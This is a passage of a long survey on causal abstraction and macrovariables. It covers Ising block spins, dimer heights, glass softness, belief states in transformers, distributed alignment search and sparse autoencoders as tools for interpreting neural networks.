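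Geiger and colleagues call an operation of this more general kind an interventional. It calculates a neuron's new rule from its old one, whereas an ordinary intervention discards the old rule. Since interventionals can change a model in any way, the paper singles out sets of them that behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Setting two different variables has the same result in either order, and when the same variable is set twice, only the second setting has an effect. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 fails the second condition, because doing it twice restores the original value. Changing the tens digit of a stored number to 5, which turns 472 into 452, meets both conditions. We can also set the hundreds or units digit before or after this change with the same result, so by this criterion the digits of one stored number are separate variables.

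An alignment map is an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that each high-level variable has its own part of the description. Turning the axes by 20° is one example. Because the map is invertible, it loses no information. After applying it, a researcher can look for a constructive abstraction in the usual way. Researchers can also train a computer to find the map, and Geiger and colleagues report using a learned rotation to find the pair-comparing algorithm in a network that had learned the task from examples.

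The paper also classifies many established methods for analysing networks as special cases of causal abstraction. This makes it easier to see which causal claim each method tests, but does not make the claims more likely to be true.

### Which maps to allow

Alignment maps introduce a new difficulty, which Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate with another circuit for comparing pairs. It has two internal wires. Wire one is 1 if the first pair is the same and 0 if it is different. Wire two, which the circuit calculates directly from all four inputs, is 1 if the final answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The output copies wire two, and nothing in the circuit depends on wire one.

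No wire records whether the second pair is the same, so the circuit does not look like the three-step algorithm. But the answer is "yes" exactly when the two pairs have the same relation, so the second pair is the same exactly when the two wires match. We can therefore describe the circuit by wire one and whether the wires match, instead of by wire one and wire two. The new description is invertible, because its two variables determine wire two. Those variables, one for each pair, also determine the output just as B₁ and B₂ do in the algorithm.

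The interventions at the two levels also agree. Suppose both pairs are the same, so that both wires are 1. To set B₁ to "different" and leave B₂ alone, we have to change wire one to 0 and keep the wires matching, so we also change wire two to 0. The output becomes "no", as the algorithm predicts. But it changes only because we overwrote wire two, which already contained the answer. Changing wire one alone would not have changed the output.

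Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, because the map gives complete control over the output in the algorithm's terms. They acknowledge that many people would say the circuit does not really use the algorithm, and they add that not every true claim about implementation explains much. Their position is consistent, but it makes implementation a very weak condition. The condition is weaker still if any invertible map is allowed. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that performs a task then implements every algorithm for it.

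One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This would exclude the map for the circuit, since whether two wires match is not a weighted sum of their values. But *Causal Abstraction* warns against building this restriction into the theory, because some networks may encode variables in ways that no rotation can separate. It cites small networks that store sequences of symbols in this way. The restriction could therefore hide variables that a network uses, although too loose a rule would attribute variables to the network that it does not use.

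The equations cannot settle this choice, because they apply in the same way to a rotation and to the map for the circuit. They determine only whether interventions at the two levels agree under a proposed map. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging a map by whether it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If we think she uses the three-step algorithm, we should expect her to be able to compare pairs of arrows too, provided she can tell up from down.

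## Tests on systems where the right macrovariable is known

When several descriptions of a network all satisfy the equations of causal abstraction, researchers need another reason to trust the method that picked one of them. One good reason would be that the method finds the right macrovariable in systems where it is already known. Researchers can test this by giving the method only the microstates of such a system and comparing its result with the known answer. A simple model of a magnet from physics is a well-understood test case, and there is a theory of why its macrovariables work.

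### Block spins

The two-dimensional Ising model represents a magnet as a square grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up, while heat disturbs them. Below a critical temperature T_c most spins agree, and above it they agree only in patches. The typical size of the patches is the correlation length ξ, which grows without limit as the temperature T approaches T_c:

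ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν).

The exponent ν is exactly 1 for this model, so halving the distance to T_c doubles the correlation length.

In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested dividing the grid into small blocks and treating each block as a single spin. With blocks of 2 × 2, the block spin can point whichever way most of its four spins do. Of the 16 possible arrangements, five have an up majority, five have a down majority, and six are ties, which a coin toss can settle. This produces a coarser grid, and we can repeat the step on that grid.

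The renormalisation group is the theory of what happens when we repeat such steps. Each step gives a new grid with new strengths for the forces between spins. A fixed point is a set of strengths that a step leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, a step that increases the grid spacing by a factor of b multiplies each kind of small deviation by b^y, where y depends on the kind of deviation. Physicists call deviations that grow (y > 0) relevant and those that shrink (y < 0) irrelevant. When b is 2, five steps multiply a deviation by 32 if y is 1 and divide it by 1,024 if y is −2.

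The exponent ν follows from how these steps change the temperature. Each step halves the correlation length ξ, measured in grid spacings, and multiplies T − T_c by 2^y. Both changes fit the formula for ξ only if ν = 1/y. So ν depends on the fixed point, not on the details of any particular magnet.

Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, the philosopher David Freeborn lists the main features that put a system in the class of the two-dimensional Ising model: two dimensions, a single quantity with up-down symmetry, and forces of sufficiently short range. Some magnets, gases and alloys belong to this class. Changing the shape of the grid or adding weak forces between more distant neighbours does not change the exponents. Forces of very long range, or a magnetic field that varies randomly from place to place, can take the system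 out of the class.

Batterman has this kind of explanation in mind when he asks why fluids and magnets behave alike. The differences between them shrink under coarse-graining, so they hardly affect large-scale behaviour. The theory also identifies many of these differences in advance, including for materials that nobody has tested.

### Learning the blocks from samples

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, tested whether a neural network could find block spins from examples. They simulated many grids and divided each into a small block, a buffer of spins around it, and the distant environment beyond the buffer. A network turned the block into a summary h, and training adjusted its weights to maximise the mutual information between h and the environment E:

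I(h; E) = Σ p(h, e) log [p(h, e) / (p(h) p(e))],

where the sum runs over all values h and e. There are far too many possible environments to list, so two further networks learned to approximate the probabilities.

The buffer keeps the network from scoring well by recording purely local detail, which would otherwise work because a spin at the edge of the block is a good predictor of the spin next to it. Only patterns that extend over a long distance help predict spins on the far side of the buffer.

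For a 2 × 2 block of spins and a summary with two possible values, the network learned to give all four spins equal weight, which is the majority rule. As a check, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also allowed four two-valued summaries per block, and each one copied a different spin. They then replaced the blocks of a 128 × 128 grid with their summaries, trained a new network on the result, and repeated this up to four times. Grids that started below the critical temperature became more ordered with each step, and those that started above it became less ordered. The temperature that separated the two groups was within 1% of the exact T_c, and the estimate of ν was 1.0 ± 0.15.

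An error of 15% is large, but the estimate still excludes the three-dimensional Ising model's value of about 0.63. More importantly, the experimenters gave the network no energy formula, no rule for forming blocks and no target exponent. They did choose the block size and the number of summaries, so they decided in advance how coarse the description would be.

The majority rule also does not fully satisfy conditional irrelevance. A block with four up spins is slightly better evidence of up spins far away than a block with three, although both count as "up". The network found the best two-valued summary, and a better summary would need more than two values.

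### Dominoes

Most people would try majority rule first for a magnet. The dimer model is a harder test because the macrovariable that governs its large-scale behaviour looks nothing like the dominoes that make up its microstates. Each microstate is an arrangement of dominoes on the edges of a square grid, with every grid point touching exactly one domino.

To find it, colour the grid points black and white like a chessboard, and walk from one square of the grid to the next, keeping track of a height. When you cross an edge with its black end on your left, add 1 if the edge has no domino and subtract 3 if it has one. If the black end is on your right, do the reverse. Walking anticlockwise around a black point takes you across four edges, exactly one of which has a domino, so the height changes by 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. Every square therefore has a definite height, and the heights form a surface.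 On a large scale, the slope of this surface behaves like an electric field.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel applied their method to this model with an 8 × 8 block and two summaries. One summary recorded the slope in one direction and the other the sum of the slopes in both directions, although nobody had given the network the rule for heights. They also scattered pairs of spins over the grid, with the two spins in each pair strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else. The network gave these spins a weight of zero. This is a good sign, because a method that only picked out strong patterns would have included them.

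The variables the network learned depended on its training objective. Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a standard network of the same type to reproduce the probabilities of the domino patterns, and its summaries had no overlap with the slopes. A network can therefore learn to imitate a system well without learning the variables that matter on a large scale.

*Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) applied a much faster version of the method to dominoes whose energy is lower when they lie side by side. At low temperature these settle into one of four striped patterns. A block's summary could give at most log 4, or two bits, of information about the environment, exactly enough to identify the pattern. Different training runs produced different pairs of summaries, but each pair distinguished all four patterns, so the runs had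 found the same cells under different labels. At high temperature, the summaries recorded slopes instead.

They also measured how quickly correlations fade with distance. The correlation of a quantity with itself at a distance r falls as 1/r^(2Δ), where Δ is its scaling dimension. For one learned quantity, which depends on the height, they estimated Δ at 1.00037 in the high-temperature limit, and the theory predicts 1. This is far more precise than the result for the magnet.

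At intermediate temperatures, the method suggested another kind of order, which appears in grids of limited size but vanishes in an infinitely large one. Gökmen and colleagues recognised this because others had already analysed the model. In an unfamiliar system, they could easily have mistaken it for a real phase of matter. Their companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), applies the method to a system that never reaches equilibrium, where particles clump together and break off again. The method located the phase transition correctly, but no one has yet proved that it must work for such systems.

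### Softness

Some liquids form a glass when cooled, becoming rigid without crystallising. In a snapshot, the particles in the glass look almost as disordered as those in the liquid, but they move far more slowly. Most hardly move, while here and there a small group suddenly rearranges.

In 2015 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues asked whether a particle's surroundings show that it is about to rearrange. They described the distances and angles between each particle and its neighbours with a list of numbers F, and trained a simple classifier to separate particles that were about to move from ones that had stayed put. A particle's softness is the classifier's score,

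S = w · F − b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. In later simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. That figure alone would not be impressive, since a classifier that gave every particle a positive score would reach 100%. It is better evidence that the chance of rearranging at temperature T varies with softness in the way physicists would expect if softness set the height of an energy barrier:

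P(rearrange | S) ∝ exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T].

Here ΔE is the barrier, which falls roughly in a straight line as softness increases, and Σ reflects the number of ways over it.

Physicists can calculate the softness of a particle, but they have not identified it with density, stress or any other known property, or derived it from the forces between particles. It might be a single physical quantity, a mixture of several, or something that only correlates with the real cause in the liquids examined so far.

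### Prediction, discovery and certification

Freeborn uses the magnet and the glass to distinguish three achievements. Prediction is accuracy on cases not used in training. Discovery is finding a candidate macrovariable, such as a block spin or softness. Certification is having good grounds to believe the candidate belongs to the physics of the system. In his view, researchers have achieved prediction and discovery for both systems, but certification only for the magnet.

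His criterion is invariance. Suppose a candidate V stands in some relation G to the behaviour we want to explain, as softness does to rearranging. Let T_irr be all the changes that should leave G intact according to a physical theory. These can include interventions on one system as well as swapping it for another made of different material. V is an effective variable if G holds after every change in T_irr, and a proxy otherwise. The definition resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance, but it also requires us to specify T_irr independently of the candidate's successes. Without this requirement, a defender could save any variable by declaring after each failure that the change was relevant.

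Testing on more data of the same kind shows only that G holds for the changes already observed, which are usually a small part of T_irr. Freeborn gives the example of a classifier that uses snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. Testing it on more photographs of wolves in snow would not reveal that it relies on the snow.

His case for the magnet combines several kinds of support:

- The renormalisation group specifies T_irr and explains why systems in the class behave alike.
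- Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, keeping the most information about a distant environment preserves the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly. These are the ones that govern behaviour on a large scale.
- The results for ν and for the dominoes agree with values that physicists already knew.

None of this requires recognising the learned rule as majority rule. Freeborn concludes that we can have good reason to trust a variable before we know what it is.

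Softness has no comparable support because physicists do not agree on a theory of glass. Some explain the slowdown mainly by how motion spreads from one region to the next, and give local structure no special role. It is therefore not settled whether softness should survive a change of material, density or method of cooling. *Relational Macrostate Theory Guides Artificial Intelligence to Learn Macro and Design Micro* presents a network that learns a macrovariable and then generates new microstates with a chosen value. Networks can thus supply more microstates to test, but we would still need to know which differences among them ought to be irrelevant.

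In 2024, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman applied the softness procedure to an artificial model whose energy barrier they had set themselves. With unlimited clean data, the procedure recovered the barrier. With a realistic amount of data, it underestimated the barrier, although its predictions were still accurate and the formula still seemed to fit. A good fit to the formula is therefore weak evidence that the variable is the right one. The result does not show that softness is a proxy, because the model is not a real glass, and Freeborn accordingly suspends judgement on softness rather than rejecting it.

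One could object that physicists studying magnets had measured similar exponents in quite different materials before the renormalisation group explained them. Even without that theory, it would have been sensible to expect much the same of the next material. A long record of success with varied glasses should then count in favour of softness as well.

Freeborn can accept much of this. He allows for a weaker certificate that rests on successful predictions instead of a fixed point, provided a theory states beforehand which changes should not matter. He mentions Ridout, Tah and Liu, who built a model of glass around softness and derived predictions about density from it. But stating a range beforehand may not require a theory. A physicist could announce that softness will work in any glass made of round particles, and then test some new ones. Success would be less reassuring than it is for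 the magnet, since nothing would explain it, and the jade collector also had a thousand successes. It would still be some reason to expect further successes. The difference between the magnet and the glass is large but probably one of degree.

### Belief states in transformers

Physicists designed the training objective for the networks in the magnet and domino experiments to find macrovariables. Language models are transformers trained mainly to predict the next word or part of a word. To test whether this kind of training also produces the right grouping, researchers have trained transformers on sequences from a source whose best possible summary they can calculate.

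The source is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain that emits a symbol at each step but whose states are hidden. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chain that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. An observer who knows the rules but not the starting state can calculate the probability of each hidden state after every symbol. These probabilities are the belief state. Before seeing any symbols, the observer assigns each of the three states a probability of 1/3.

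| Digits seen so far | Next is "0" | Next is "1" | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every history that ends in 0, 1 leads to the last row, so all of these histories realise one belief state. The belief states that the observer keeps returning to correspond to the causal states of the process. A belief state is more than a forecast of the next digit. The table shows that the next digit is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but the uncertainty about the digit after that differs.

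When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. For a process called Mess3, the points form a fractal of triangles within triangles. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, recorded its activations for every possible input, and used linear regression to look for a flat slice of the activations that matched the belief states. In the last layer, where each activation was a list of 64 numbers, they found a two-dimensional slice that contained the fractal.

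Regression can produce impressive pictures by accident, so the experiment included controls. A regression fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs collapsed the fractal to a point. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

In Mess3, however, belief states and forecasts of the next symbol are linear functions of each other and carry the same information, so the fractal isn't evidence that the transformer represented anything beyond the forecast it was trained to make. Better evidence comes from a second process, which emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states inside the transformer with the distances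 between the true belief states, and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. When they compared them with the distances between next-digit forecasts instead, R² was only 0.31. The transformer therefore distinguished histories that differ only in what they imply about later digits. The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

### How far the result extends

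*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later explained how a transformer can arrive at these states. An ideal observer updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, handles all earlier symbols at once. In a one-layer transformer, the paper found, attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if the symbols were independent pieces of evidence. This produces a fractal with the wrong shape, which the next part of the layer transforms into approximately the right one.

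Their theory also predicted when a transformer with a single attention head, the unit that assigns weights to earlier symbols, would fail. In Mess3, the chain moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and a symbol seen n places back should have a weight of about (1 − 3x)^n. If x is 0.4, the weights are −0.2, 0.04, −0.008 and so on. They alternate in sign because the chain usually leaves its state, so evidence for a state one step ago is evidence against it now. A single head cannot assign negative weights. As predicted, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the fractal, and adding a second head fixed this. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence than a good fit, although it comes from very small networks and a single family of processes.

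In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running side by side, with one symbol for each combination of their outputs. Representing a joint belief about all five processes takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take only ten in total. When the processes were independent, so that separate beliefs lose no information, the activations came to occupy about ten dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242. When the processes affected one another in ways that separate beliefs miss, the transformers still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only gradually. Training thus favours simple groupings, and early on this led the transformers to merge histories that called for different predictions.

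All these networks were small and had been trained only on sequences from the process being studied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to nine billion weights. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, with no further training, and used regression to look for belief states in its activations near the end of the sequence. For the largest model, the regression used 4,096 activations per position but was fitted to only 1,000 positions, so it could have matched those positions perfectly whatever the activations contained. They therefore scored it on 4,000 other positions. Across 40 processes, R² in the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote the belief state in later layers, the models' predictions generally moved towards those the new belief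 implied.

These scores are less decisive than they look, because sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it also gave surprisingly high scores for most processes. The evidence is therefore the gap between the two sets of scores. Balcells and colleagues chose processes with distinctive belief states, and under some other settings the gap disappeared. The models' predictions were typically only about as good as those of a forecaster who remembers the last three to five letters. Every belief state also implies a forecast of the next letter, so overwriting the belief state overwrites that forecast too. Balcells and colleagues could change beliefs without changing the forecast, and the change was still detectable in later layers, but they do not know whether it affected predictions of later letters.

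### When nobody has the answer

The transformer experiments show that ordinary training on prediction can lead a network to group its inputs in the mathematically optimal way, but not that it must. A hand-built transformer solves the task with two random digits perfectly, yet regression does not find the belief states in it.

In each of these experiments, the researchers could calculate the right macrovariable and then look for it, but nobody can do this for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues point out that the calculation becomes impossible as the hidden process grows, and the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has. A language model must therefore leave something out, and their theory does not yet predict what.

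To judge a variable that predicts well in a language model, we would also need to know which changes in the input should not affect it. For a hidden Markov model, we know this before the experiment begins, because two histories with the same belief state give the same predictions about the future. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that separates true statements from false ones in encyclopedias but fails on statements in novels. The direction is a proxy if fiction should have made no difference, but if it should have, the researchers have merely tested a good variable outside its range. Physicists can answer the equivalent question about a magnet by checking whether the change is relevant in the renormalisation group sense, but there is no such theory for text.

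## Intervention experiments that look for high-level variables in neural networks

Nobody can calculate the right macrovariables for ordinary text, so researchers guess an algorithm that a language model might use, overwrite part of its activations, and check whether the output changes as it would if the guess were right. They have to choose which part to overwrite, and single neurons are usually the wrong choice, even though they are the obvious one.

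### Why single neurons are the wrong units

Features share neurons partly because the number of neurons is limited. Also, a neuron in the next layer can read a feature spread over a hundred neurons as easily as one that has a neuron to itself, so training does little to separate features. Overwriting one neuron therefore usually changes several features and may change none of them completely.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 finding by Andrej Karpathy that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information. But a method that examines only single neurons, or separate groups of them, will miss any variable that shares its neurons with another.

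### One interchange intervention, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that answers "true" if both of its inputs are 1. It resembles the earlier network whose axes were turned by 20°, except that these turn the other way. The activations of its two hidden neurons are

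h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

To test whether the network stores its first input in h₁ and its second in h₂ and then combines them, we take 0, 1 as the base (the input the network is processing) and 1, 1 as the source. In the algorithm, copying the record of the first input from the source turns 0, 1 into 1, 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, we replace the base's value of h₁, −0.34, with the source's, 0.60. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer is still "false".

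The hypothesis about the algorithm was right, but we looked for the variable in the wrong place. The network records its first input along the slanted direction a = (0.94, 0.34). If b stands for the base's activations and s for the source's, we can swap only the part that lies along a:

new activations = b + (a·s − a·b)a.

Here a·s is 1 and a·b is 0, so the new activations are (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The network now outputs "true", as predicted.

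With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 tests of the first variable. Swapping along the slanted direction passes all of them. Swapping h₁ fails only the test above, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tests passed, is 15/16, or 0.94, even though h₁ is the wrong unit. We can only interpret an IIA by comparing it with the score of a useless intervention. Here, the algorithm predicts "false" in 12 of the 16 tests, so an intervention that always produced "false" would score 0.75.

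### Distributed alignment search

We could find the slanted direction because we knew the weights and what they did. For a network that has learned its own weights, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from examples:

1. State an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
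2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm to find out what the answer should be.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives this answer a higher probability.
6. Repeat with many other pairs, then measure the IIA.

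The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. Step 5 adjusts it by gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, which makes many small changes to reduce an error. The error is −log P(predicted answer), averaged over the pairs. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own k coordinates, and the swap can copy each variable's coordinates from a different source.

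DAS can improve a poor rotation in small steps because rotations vary continuously. A choice of neurons cannot be adjusted this way, so finding the best 16 out of 32 may require trying all 601,080,390 combinations.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies DAS to sentence structure in several languages. It uses the swap formula above, with a learned direction instead of one known from the weights.

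### Same or different

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network they had trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The hand-built network described earlier stored each relation in separate neurons, but they did not know in advance how the trained network would solve the task. Each object was a list of random numbers. After 1.92 million training examples, the network answered correctly every time, even for objects that were not in its training data.

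They compared three algorithms. One stores both relations ("same" or "different" for each pair), another stores only the first pair's relation, and the last stores only which object came first. All three always give the right answer if the remaining steps are correct, so the network's behaviour could not distinguish them. Since half of the predicted answers were "yes", guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5. These are the results for the first layer:

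| Method | Both relations | First pair's relation | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| DAS, 32 neurons, 16 dimensions per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The rotation revealed two variables that no tested group of neurons came close to matching. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same pairs used to train DAS, so they may be slightly too high. But a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, so DAS is very unlikely to have memorised its 640,000 training examples.

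The evidence that no group of neurons would work is weaker. The search tried only 32 groups, all of adjacent neurons, and missed the better match in the last row. DAS can also miss a good rotation. In the network with 16 neurons, it found a nearly perfect rotation for both relations together. Half of that rotation should work almost as well for the first relation alone, yet DAS reached an IIA of only 0.90 when it searched for that relation separately. A low IIA may therefore mean that the search failed.

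A high IIA does not show what the swapped dimensions contain. The IIA could be high whether they record "same" or record both objects for later layers to compare. Geiger and colleagues therefore applied another rotation to the dimensions for the first relation, to search for a smaller part that recorded the first object. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. As far as this test shows, two circles and two squares are realisers of one internal state, and the later layers have no information about which pair it was. The objects might still be present in some form that a rotation cannot isolate.

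The same test gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, then he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a car. DAS found dimensions that seemed to record whether one word implied the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But these dimensions could be split into some that recorded one word and some that recorded the other, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had kept information about both words, and later layers could work out the relation from it. A perfect score for a macrovariable therefore does not guarantee that the network has discarded the differences between the macrovariable's realisers.

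### A price range in a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an early language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy, and gradually forces each weight to 0 or 1.

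They tested four hypotheses about what Alpaca stores before it answers:

| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

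Some pairs of inputs make an especially good test of the lower-limit variable. Suppose the base asks whether 1 dollar is between 2 and 6 dollars, and the source asks whether 9 dollars is between 3 and 7. Both answers are "no", but the base amount is below its lower limit, while the source amount is above its upper limit. If we copy "above the lower limit" from the source, the base answer should change to "yes", because the base amount now counts as above the lower limit and was already below the upper one. If the part of the network we copied stored only the final answer, the base answer would stay "no".

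The two successful hypotheses are compatible, because a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. Wu and colleagues found the checks most clearly just after the amount in the prompt, around the tenth of 32 layers, and again at the last word before the answer. Each variable needed 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400, which is far more than a single direction. The table gives the highest scores across many positions and seven layers, which raises every hypothesis's score somewhat. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because an intervention sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

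Alpaca is now an old model, and researchers have since used DAS to study less tidy algorithms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that language models compare quantities such as 900 metres and 2 kilometres using separate rules of thumb for the numbers and the units, rather than converting both to the same unit. Its DAS interventions support this by showing that the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units both influence the model's decision. If unit conversion had been the only hypothesis tested, DAS could at most have given it a poor score, without suggesting the better hypothesis.

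### Searching without a hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a hypothesis. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activations x from a long list of numbers f, most of which are zero for any given input:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder's weights W_enc and constants b_enc turn x into f, and σ is a rule that keeps the entries from being negative. The decoder turns f into x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

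‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where the first term measures how badly x̂ matches x, and S(f) is a penalty that grows with the use of the list. A larger λ means fewer active entries and a rougher copy. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in the original activations. Researchers usually work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

The researcher chooses the length of the list, or dictionary size, and this affects what the SAE finds. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded plain text, an example of what is called feature splitting. One might hope that the splitting would stop with a large enough dictionary, leaving a complete list of the network's basic features.

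In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Some latents improved the reconstruction of the model's activations because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had. They then trained further SAEs on the directions of an existing SAE's latents, to see whether those latents could be broken down. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

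Their example of coloured shapes shows why larger dictionaries merge some features as well as splitting others into smaller parts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both SAEs can reconstruct the network's activations equally well, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger one because fewer of its latents are active, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

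Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They are uncertain whether such a set exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Their conclusion is reasonable and counts strongly against the idea that a network has one correct set of macrovariables for every purpose.

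Some variables are still better than others for explaining a particular effect. Conditional irrelevance is always relative to such an effect, but the SAE's objective depends only on the activations x, not on what the network does with them. If a later layer treats all blue things alike, "blue" is the right variable for explaining that layer's response, and "blue square" is too specific, as "scarlet" was for the pigeon that pecked at anything red. If another layer responds only to blue squares, "blue square" is the right variable for explaining its response. Making the dictionary larger could not show which variable is right for a given layer, but intervening on the latents and observing how that layer responds could.

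### Features that are not single directions

SAEs and DAS both rely on some form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the narrow form, each feature has its own direction. The broad form allows a variable to occupy several dimensions, as in Alpaca, as long as a rotation can separate them from the rest.

Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A circle needs a plane, so the days are an exception to the narrow claim that each variable is represented by a single direction, but not to the broader claim that allows subspaces with more dimensions. DAS can swap the whole plane if k, the number of dimensions it swaps, is set to 2.

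Some small networks violate the broad form as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. These networks read the sequence one symbol at a time and stored it in what the researchers called an "onion" code. The direction of the activations encodes a symbol's identity, and their order of magnitude encodes its position in the sequence.

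Here is a simplified version with two symbols. Let A be the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1), and let the first three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1),

and A, B, B is (1, 0.11). Each sequence has its own code, so no information is lost. But the first and third symbols share the same two directions, and no rotation can separate them, for the same reason that no rotation can separate the tens digit of 472 from its hundreds digit. A method limited to rotations could find the sequence as a whole but not the variable "third symbol".

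Geiger, Harding and Icard report no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and colleagues find strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts non-linearly. These claims are compatible, because Sutter and colleagues are writing about neural networks in general, and a network can encode a concept that nobody has tested as a variable by intervention. Both papers cite the onion codes and the work of Engels and colleagues.

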